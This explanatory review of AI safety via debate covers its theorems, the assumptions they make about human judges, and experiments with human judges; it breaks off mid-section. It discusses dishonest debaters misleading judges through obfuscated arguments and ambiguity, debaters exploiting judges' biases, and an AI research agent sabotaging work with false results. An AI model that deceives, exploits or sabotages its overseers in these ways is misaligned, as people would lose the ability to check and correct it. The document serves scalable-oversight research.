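# Testing whether human judges satisfy the assumptions of AI debate theory

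## How debate works and where the human judge comes in

AI safety via debate, usually called "debate", is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Much of the later theory consists of proofs that honesty is a winning strategy under suitable rules and assumptions.

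### The supervision problem

Training an AI system to do what people want usually takes human feedback at some stage, and how much a person can contribute depends on the task. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do, such as how to label a photograph. For other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, hardly anyone could control the robot's joints themselves, but anyone can watch it try and say whether it went well. For still others, people cannot judge even the result, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on this last kind of task scalable oversight.

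*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. The resulting paper may look fine, and even an expert would have trouble discovering from it what the agent had done.

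Training against a weak evaluator can also make a system worse at the real task. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, Irving compared this to the board game Go, where a program that trains long enough against one weak opponent learns moves that work only on that opponent and then loses badly to a strong player. A human evaluator whose ability stays fixed while the AI system improves is roughly like the weak opponent.

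### The debate game

In the 2018 game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to cover for the other. The rules don't require anyone to lie, and both debaters may give the same answer, though experimenters often assign one of them a false answer to see whether a liar can win.

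Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. At each stage, the judge might have been sure of a wrong answer because they lacked a fact that the next statement supplied. The debate stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

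The debaters follow a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, rather than listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. A debater who abandons the line ("Wait, no, Hawaii!") loses. The judge can treat that one line as evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their moves well. Irving and colleagues rest the method on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

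Their first test involved no human. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and the AI judge, an image classifier, received only six pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the classifier picks among ten digits when it works alone and between two in a debate, although the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best.

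Experiments with people usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues to the judge for one answer, right or wrong. The judge hears a capable advocate in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding an opponent. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy when the debaters have read a passage that the judge cannot see, because they reveal evidence from it. Researchers have found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic with a weak judge and stronger debaters.

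### One debate, step by step

Most disputes worth debating are more complex than the vacation example, and theorists have given them a more definite structure, called recursive debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with an example from software. An AI system, the coder, writes a large and complex pull request (a proposed change to a program's code). Having a human expert read every pull request during training would be far too expensive, so a second AI system reviews the change, and the two debate.

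The reviewer opens by claiming that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The debate is now only about that function, not the rest of the pull request. The coder defends the function by tracing through it on that input to show that it returns the right value. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library (a ready-made package of code), and claims that the library function doesn't behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation is for a different version of the library than the one in the production environment, where the code will run. The judge looks up the version number, and whichever debater was right about it wins.

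A debater narrows the dispute by breaking a claim into smaller claims, called subclaims. A decomposition is one way of breaking up a claim, together with a rule for combining the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. For the trace, the rule is "and", so the function returns the right value if every step is right. For a claim about what the scientific literature supports, the rule might be a majority vote over studies. The question about the version number is a leaf question, meaning that it is at the bottom of the decomposition and small enough for the judge to answer directly.

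Debate can greatly reduce the amount of checking. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the splitting continues for six levels, the tree has a million leaf questions, but the debate visits only one of them. An error at that leaf can therefore make the whole verdict wrong. If the judge misreads the version number, the wrong debater receives the reward, and the training process uses a false verdict on the entire pull request.

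Theorists want debate rules to guarantee both completeness, meaning that an honest debater with a good argument can win, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest debater cannot benefit from a false answer. Either one is easy to guarantee alone. For example, a judge who rejected every pull request would never reward bad code, but would never accept good code either.

### What a limited judge can settle

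The best-known result about debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can settle only fairly easy questions. If a single AI system gives it a solution to check, H can also settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

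With two debaters it can go further. Suppose Alice wants H to say yes to a question q and Bob wants it to say no. Under optimal play the answer is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H sees the full exchange and says yes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

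Irving and colleagues show how debate works for counting primes. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 170. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 170, so at least one is false. She might correctly claim 95 below 500, which leaves her claiming 75 above. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split that count too, and after about ten halvings they reach a single number that Alice has counted wrongly. It might be 871, which she counted as prime but which is 13 times 67. The judge only has to do simple arithmetic and check that one number. Because Bob can expose a wrong total this way, Alice's best strategy is to give the right one at the start. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes about a hundred halvings, whereas checking each number would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks.

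The judge may not need to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the places in the transcript a judge must look at. For problems in a slightly extended version of PSPACE, that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

These results assume debaters who play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present their result as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

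### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half contains the lie, but a debater with limited computing power may not. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the debaters, mostly over physics problems, before judges who didn't know the answers. The researchers found several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and deliberate ambiguity, and changed the rules to block them. They then found that they couldn't block a dishonest debater from building a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate.

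Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found. Standard tests quickly show that it isn't prime, without revealing the factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime and gives a two-part argument: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but knowing which one, at this split and at every later one, would amount to factoring the number. So the honest debater guesses, and the debate almost certainly ends in a narrow range of numbers that contains no factor. The judge checks that range and finds no factor, so the dishonest debater wins even though the judge has made no mistake.

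Distrusting any long argument that the opponent insists is flawed would not solve the problem, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, nearly every step that anyone checks turns out fine, and one debater vouches for the argument while the other disputes it. Barnes and Christiano granted that the factoring example is artificial, and that an honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a primality proof are much easier to find than factors. They saw no comparable solution in the physics debates. In one honest argument that they mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf question to favour the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

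Theorists can avoid the problem by giving up recursion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a scheme in which one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, the other points to a step, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater can then win efficiently, but for hard problems the written argument may be far too long to produce.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but give the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability without having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The human judges only in the last round, where the prover's reward depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the human's answer.

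In the factoring case, the estimator can spread a little doubt over every range. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it gains almost nothing by disputing any one of those probabilities. However, some correct arguments lose because a small change in the probabilities of their subclaims would overturn them. Theorists still consider the problem unsolved. After the protocol became public in 2025, Irving, one of its inventors, told 80,000 Hours about obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

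### The judge as a mathematical object

In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step, with no account of how it reaches the answer. Debate theory models the judge as a human oracle, which takes a question and returns yes or no, in some versions with an element of chance. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier debate theory treats human judgment as a black box in this way. Their own protocol does too, and its human judge evaluates only the last subclaim that the debaters reach.

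The 2018 theorem shows that for each problem in PSPACE, some judge algorithm H makes debate work. People who run debates can select and instruct human judges, but they can't design a judge for each problem. Irving and colleagues wrote that "whether humans are sufficient judges is an empirical question". They worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion, and they wondered whether a judge could check a step in a proof without knowing what its technical terms meant. Debaters might also learn to exploit a judge's biases, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge hacking.

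A judge who is nearly always right may not be good enough. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. It constructs cases in which a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d times k mistakes when k of the verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the system sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. These are worst cases, and a real judge's errors may do less harm, depending on how often the judge goes wrong and on which questions. The proofs take such things as given, so they don't show whether a real person, ruling on the one small claim a debate comes down to, behaves like the oracle.

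## What each debate theorem assumes about the human judge

These proofs place conditions on the human, the debaters, and the argument. The human must, for example, be right about the final question. The debaters need enough computing power and sensible probabilities, and the argument must not fail when one small piece of it is slightly off. Experiments on people can test the conditions on the human directly. They can't test the conditions on the debaters, and for the argument they can only measure how large the slight errors are. The condition on the human has changed with almost every new protocol.

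### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm H that always gives the same answer for the same transcript. That answer counts as the truth about the transcript, so the theorem does not allow for judge error.

When the judge is a real person, the debate must end at a statement that person can judge correctly. It ends when a debater gives up, however sure the judge feels. The judge's belief must therefore be true once two strong debaters have nothing left to say that would change it. Someone could be excellent at ordinary questions and still fail this condition, for instance by holding a false belief that no true statement would change. To test it, an experimenter could take questions with known answers, let each debate run until neither side can change the judge's mind, and count how often the judge ends up wrong.

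When the material is too large to show the judge in full, the debaters reveal parts of it, and debate then works only if they can't fake those parts. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads, for example, if the judge never sees the coin.

Irving and colleagues also expected that people would not have time to judge every debate. They proposed training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates, after comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates. In that case, the H in the theorem is an AI judge that imitates a person and makes the person's errors as well as some of its own.

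### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduced the scheme in which one debater writes out the whole argument and the other points to a step. The paper splits H into a machine M, which represents written instructions for solving the problem, and an oracle O, which represents human judgment. M can call on O at any step.

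In the main version, O answers at random. Each call is like picking a person at random from some population and asking them the question, so the probability that O answers yes is the share of the population who would answer yes. Each call is an independent draw.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The AI system is instructed to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Debater A leaves one out and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would call it flawed. Debater B can accept this estimate or stop the debate. If B stops the debate, human raters judge whether the study is flawed, and A wins if the share who say it is comes close enough to 3/4.

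The raters' answers establish what people think of the study, which may differ from whether it is flawed. If three quarters of them misunderstand the study's design and wrongly call it flawed, 3/4 is still the right answer under the theorem. The model accounts well for disagreement among raters but not at all for errors they share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect real oracles to be flawed, and leave open whether debate can work when O gives wrong answers on a limited or randomly chosen set of questions.

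The theorem also needs M to be "K-Lipschitz", meaning that if the share of people saying yes shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance that M outputs yes shifts by less than K points. This is a condition on the argument. The theorem's assumptions about the human judges are that these shares stay constant and that the answers are independent. If 75% of raters say yes one week and 60% of a similar group say yes the next, and sampling error doesn't explain the difference, there is no single O to which the theorem can apply. Asking one person fifty times doesn't give fifty independent answers, because people remember what they said.

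The debaters' task is also demanding, because they have to predict the shares accurately from what they learned about human judgment in training, without asking anyone.

### Prover-estimator debate

In this protocol, the human oracle has one fixed answer to each question. The protocol queries it only in the last round, where the stakes depend on p, the estimator's probability for the leaf question. If the human answers yes, a prover who said "too low" earns 1 − p, and one who said "too high" loses the same amount (0.3 when p is 0.7). If the human answers no, a prover who said "too high" earns p, and one who said "too low" loses p.

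Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer to a leaf question as the answer O gives. The correct answer to each claim above is whatever the combining rule returns from the correct answers below it, and so on up to the original question. In the pull-request example, suppose the judge misreads the library's version number and answers no when the true answer is yes. Under this definition, "no" is still the correct answer to that leaf question, and the correct verdict on the pull request is the one that follows from it.

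The main theorem excludes human error by definition. It shows that, given its other conditions, training rewards debaters for the answers that people's leaf judgments imply. It does not show whether those answers are true, which only evidence about people can settle.

The 2025 version of the paper did include a separate ground truth. Its eighth section assumed one fixed, correct oracle and a distribution of human oracles, each a noisy copy of the correct one. Because humans could be wrong, every leaf question needed enough independent pieces of evidence that most of the pieces would point to the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that questioning the oracle cannot establish this independence, since it depends on how the evidence came about. The July 2026 version, which corrects the definition of stability, no longer has that section.

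The soundness proof shows that for any prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, whose probabilities the prover can't on average distinguish from the truth. The human only answers yes or no, so the proof doesn't require people to be good with probabilities.

Completeness also requires the honest prover to be able to answer every subclaim and to find a stable decomposition, one in which slight errors about the subclaims can't change the verdict much. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing on average even when the decomposition is unstable.

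### Who checks the decomposition

Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems with a simpler game. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob shows that her decomposition is too sensitive to errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, weighted towards those that matter most, and the game continues from there until it reaches a leaf question. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas soundness in prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions.

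O's answers are again correct by definition, but people must also be able to verify that the rule for combining the subclaims is valid. For example, if the rule is that a statistical assumption counts as justified when most of the correct published papers support it, someone has to agree that this is a good enough reason. Li and colleagues allow the protocol to reject valid decompositions that are hard to check, but not to accept invalid ones.

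They also describe work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) that removes the second debater. One of its results applies to computations whose outcome stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are corrupted. This is a condition on the argument, and it allows for some human error.

### A random human inside a machine

Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* brings human error back into view. It models the human as a function

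H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. M is again a machine that consults the human, but it now stands for the whole design of the debate: whether debaters may give counterarguments, when a human is consulted, and how the judges are trained. The assumption is that M(H), the machine run with that human, is safe.

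This assumption covers noise in H's answers, because M must query H often enough to correct for it. It also covers systematic error, because M(H) must stay safe even where H is wrong in the same way every time. One way to make this plausible is to assume that H makes systematic errors on only a small fraction of questions, whichever ones they are.

The condition now depends on the procedure M as well as the judges, since a clumsy procedure could fail with good judges and a careful one might succeed with mediocre ones. An experiment should therefore train its judges as M prescribes and question them at the points where M would. Asking untrained volunteers the questions on their own does not test the condition.

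### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Whom or what it binds | Which guarantee needs it | What one could observe in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is right once neither debater can change their mind (2018) | Human | Both | Errors on questions with known answers, after a debate has run its course |
| Debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power (2018) | Debaters | Both | Nothing |
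| Answers are independent draws with fixed probabilities (doubly-efficient) | Human | Both | Whether the share saying yes holds still across days and fresh samples |
| Debaters predict human answers accurately (doubly-efficient) | Debaters | Both | Fresh human answers to compare with the predictions |
| Small shifts in the answers barely move the result (doubly-efficient) | Argument | Both | How large the shifts are |
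| The human's leaf answer is the correct one (prover-estimator; Li and colleagues) | Human, by definition | Both | Agreement with answers established in some other way |
| The honest prover can answer every subclaim (prover-estimator) | Debaters | Completeness | Nothing |
| The prover can't tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth (prover-estimator) | Debaters | Soundness | Nothing; people's own calibration is a different quantity |
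| A stable decomposition exists (prover-estimator; Li and colleagues) | Argument | Completeness | How large the errors about subclaims are |
| People can verify the combining rule (Li and colleagues) | Human | Soundness if they accept bad rules, completeness if they reject too many good ones | Whether verdicts through the subclaims match verdicts on the whole |
| M(H) is safe (Irving's post) | Human and procedure together | Safety of the whole procedure | Errors of trained judges inside the full procedure |

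Experiments on people can't test the assumptions in the two prover-estimator rows that constrain the debaters. For example, a study showing that judges are overconfident would not refute the soundness theorem, though it might be a good reason not to rely on the theorem in practice.

### Properties the theorems don't name

Li and colleagues' result requires decomposition consistency, though none of these results use that term. By their definition, any decomposition that the protocol accepts must give the correct answer to the claim when its subclaims are answered correctly. Two accepted decompositions of the same claim therefore can't disagree. If, with real judges, a claim comes out true when a debater splits it by cause but false when a debater splits it by date, then at least one of the rules was invalid or at least one leaf answer was wrong, and the debater determined the verdict by choosing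 how to split the claim.

Calibration matters because the people who run debates will be tempted to use the judge's stated confidence, even though no theorem does. They have to decide when a question is small enough for a human to answer, and the judge's confidence is the obvious signal. They may also want to give confident verdicts more weight. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as a research problem whether weighting human ratings by the raters' confidence would improve training. This weighting can only help if more confident raters are also more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that highly confident judgments after a debate were more reliable, which is somewhat encouraging. However, its debates concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries, which are very different from leaf questions in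 a trained debate.

An oracle is a function of the exact question it receives, so the prover-estimator theorem allows O to answer yes to one wording of a question and no to another with the same meaning. If real judges did this, debaters could exploit it, because they write the questions. The prover-estimator protocol makes the prover supply the last piece of evidence without seeing the rest of the debate. This keeps the prover's answers consistent with one another but doesn't stop it from learning which phrasings people like. Researchers have begun to test judges for this kind of weakness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage when the correct answer is known.

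### How many human answers a debate needs

Most of these protocols need at most one human answer per debate. The judge in the 2018 protocol gives one verdict. Doubly-efficient debate with a deterministic oracle needs at most one answer, about the disputed step, and prover-estimator debate uses one in its last round.

With a random oracle, the number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with K². In the proof, the verifier draws 192d² ln 100 answers, where d is 150K. For K = 1, that is about 20 million answers to one question. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so the exact figure means little, but the reason it is so large also applies to experiments. The verifier has to tell whether the true share of yes answers is within about a sixth of a percentage point of the debater's claim, and distinguishing percentages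 that finely takes an enormous sample. If B never disputes a step, the debate needs no human answers.

Each run of Li and colleagues' protocol takes one human answer and may miss the lie. They show that a false claim loses a run with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the sensitivity of the combining rule and d is the depth of the debate. Suppose each claim rests on a majority vote among 99 studies, Alice says that two thirds of them support her, and the debate goes three levels deep. Then ρ is 4, so if Alice is lying, she loses at least one run in 64 on average. About 190 runs would catch her with 95% probability, whereas reading every leaf would take about 970,000 answers. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats the human as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ answers to find the flaw, so no such protocol can do much better.

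In the theorem, an honest Alice wins all 190 runs because the oracle is never wrong. If the judge instead errs at random on 1% of leaf questions, Alice would lose at least one run about 85% of the time, so a rule that rejects any claim with a single loss would reject most true claims. The rule could allow a few losses, but an honest debater loses 1% of her runs and a liar may lose as few as 2.5%, so telling them apart reliably takes many more runs. A judge who is right 99% of the time would pass most tests of human accuracy but isn't accurate enough here, even before a dishonest Bob starts looking for questions the judge gets wrong.

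*Debate is efficient with your time* introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the input and the transcript that a judge must read to decide correctly. In the basic construction, Alice writes down the result of every step (a logic gate) in a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step, and the two values that went into it, a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s steps.

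For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors put the number of bits the judge must read at around 20. Nearly all of them are used for the pointer, since it takes 20 bits to single out one place among a million, and the judge checks only one step. The number grows slowly with the length of the computation, reaching about 43 bits for a trillion steps by the same formula. Letting the judge sample at random hardly reduces it, because even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

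These numbers suggest that a judge would need little reading time, but reading twenty bits can't be counted as making twenty human judgments. The judge in these proofs is an algorithm that is either deterministic or chooses at random what to read. It is still an open problem how many questions about human values or opinions such a debate would add.

### What the safety case takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They argue that debate training would make the agent honest in all but a small fraction of cases, and that the remaining dishonesty would be tolerable in that setting.

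One of their key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human inputs "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers, over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". "Correct" here has to mean true, so this assumption supplies what the prover-estimator theorem leaves out. It is also weaker than any assumption in the theorems, because "sufficiently reliably" permits some errors. The relevant distribution is the induced one, made up of the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, so accuracy on an ordinary sample of questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on these. The assumption also allows simulated human input, which requires the imitation to be good as well as the human.

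Buhl and colleagues try to make this easier by limiting the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as which caching rule suits a piece of software, and excluding questions that involve value judgments. Each task would take a person roughly one to three working weeks. Buhl and colleagues expect people to have less systematic bias on such questions. An experimenter could test this prediction by comparing people's bias on leaf questions from AI research with their bias on leaf questions from other fields.

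According to the sketch, no one can yet use it to make a strong safety argument. Irving's post identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate, and notes that the sketch and Anthropic's research agenda do too. Having more people answer reduces random error but not systematic error, and training gives the debaters an incentive to find systematic errors.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) offers a newer argument against the hope that AI research is a safe domain. It concerns AI agents that do alignment research, which is part of what the agent in the sketch would do. It argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that the mistakes may not resemble human ones. If that is right, reviewers' past success with human colleagues' papers is weak evidence for good human input.

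Correct answers to every leaf question might not be enough either. The blog version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to aggregate correlated evidence. Suppose a conclusion is supported by ten experiments that all use the same faulty dataset. A judge could correctly answer that each experiment reports a positive result, but the combined verdict would be far too confident unless someone noticed the shared dataset.

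## What experiments with human debate judges have measured

Since 2019, researchers have shown human judges thousands of debates and consultancies, and have almost always scored the judge's final choice between two answers. Scoring that choice comes close to testing the 2018 theorem's assumption that the judge is right once neither debater can change the judge's mind, although most of the debates stopped after a fixed number of rounds. It provides much less evidence about the leaf judgments that the later proofs rely on.

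Researchers call the usual design sandwiching. As the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, experimenters choose questions that an expert can answer and the judge can't, then test whether a debate brings the judge up to the expert's accuracy.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments that an OpenAI team ran in the second half of 2019 with people as the debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

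At first, the debaters wrote free text in turns of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to collect verdicts from crowd workers, who tended to rush. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably pick the honest side. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take over the conversation.

The team then made the debates recursive, with the judge's verdict on the last round deciding the whole debate. This blocked some of the evasion but made ambiguous language a bigger problem. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with the air, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means the ice alone, its displacement increases, but the tub needn't overflow.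 The dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the step being challenged, and the honest debater couldn't reliably explain the trick within the 250-character limit.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step was later attacked. The honest debater can attack the step that is false under the meaning the copy gives or, if the copy's answers vary, show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had people replay the debate from the point where an answer had changed. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle problems in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is thought to be larger.

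Barnes and colleagues chose a high target partly because checking it was faster than comparing conditions statistically. Their work is therefore more useful as a catalogue of ways a debate can fail than as a measurement of judges. It also reveals a risk in measuring judges on leaf questions, which are small claims taken from a long argument. A judge who sees one without its context may answer a different question from the one the debaters had in mind.

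### Debates about a hidden text

Later researchers wanted many questions with known answers, and several used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. They gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the story. Some workers had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had the arguments as well. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

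The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but the judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them. These results mostly describe judges who answered quickly. In the single-turn experiment, the typical judge with access to the arguments took less than a minute.

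In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the story from the judge and allowed more time for the debate. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and the software marked exact quotations so the judge could trust them. The researchers recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them from the New York University debate team. Judges stated a probability after each round and decided when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round.

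With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the advantage disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, which left little deception for an opponent to expose. The comparison between the human conditions is also imperfect, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the group of debaters changed in between.

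Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved AI debaters' arguments by having GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each and a model choose the most persuasive one. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and well-explained verdicts rather than accuracy. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

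The same paper contains the most encouraging result on optimisation, that AI judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive and less accurate as consultants become more persuasive. This may not hold for human judges.

The two experiments got different results for very confident judges. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Their judges were, if anything, underconfident. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since Khan and colleagues didn't let judges report more than 95% confidence.

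### The abandoned coding experiment

The debaters in these story experiments had more information than the judge, but not necessarily more skill. Researchers at New York University tried to create a gap in skill by having people who couldn't program judge debates about code. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was right. The judges could use a search engine but hardly did.

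The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy questions, the models couldn't argue competently for a wrong output, and one debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. On harder questions, they made too many mistakes on both sides. The judges did so well with a single consultant that the researchers decided the test wasn't valid and dropped the project in that form. They didn't count this against debate, because an opponent can only prove useful if a liar alone with the judge would often succeed.

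### Judges who already have a view

Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had not read the stories being debated, so in 91% of debates their initial confidence in either answer was within five percentage points of 50%. Judges outside the experiment will often start with a belief, and it may be false.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose as judges 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges rated fact-checked claims as true or false before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which argued with citations in three rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

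Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges with mainstream beliefs, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after debates and about 56% after consultancies. Sceptics reached 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Consultants did harm mainly when they argued against judges who had started out right, about half of whom gave up the correct answer.

The experiment is a weaker test of bias than you would expect from its recruitment. Before any intervention, sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than the others, so their general outlook had little effect on their answers to these claims. Judges also remained overconfident after debates. Their Brier score, a penalty that is largest for confident errors, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

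### Ten unfamiliar technologies

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accepted by NeurIPS in 2026, reports on 507 human judges. Each judge saw only one debate or consultancy, so earlier sessions could not affect their judgments. The researchers, many of them at the University of Buenos Aires, chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, including mirror molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

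One pair of statements concerns American policy on supersonic travel in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. According to the false one, the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each had three turns of at most 100 words and had to keep to a consistent position on the whole topic, so the debater defending the false statement had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

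#### How the researchers balanced prior beliefs

Before reading anything, participants chose between two general statements about the topic, for example that people have or haven't developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous". They wanted about equal numbers of each so they could detect both debates that misled people and debates that corrected them. If one group was too large, a script removed some of its members at random.

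The main debate condition ended up with 47 grounded and 45 erroneous judges, while the consultancy condition remained uneven, with 48 grounded and 32 erroneous. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and gave their confidence, both before and after the debate. Initial accuracy on this question differed between the conditions, at 41.3% for debate and 51.3% for consultancy.

#### Debate and consultancy

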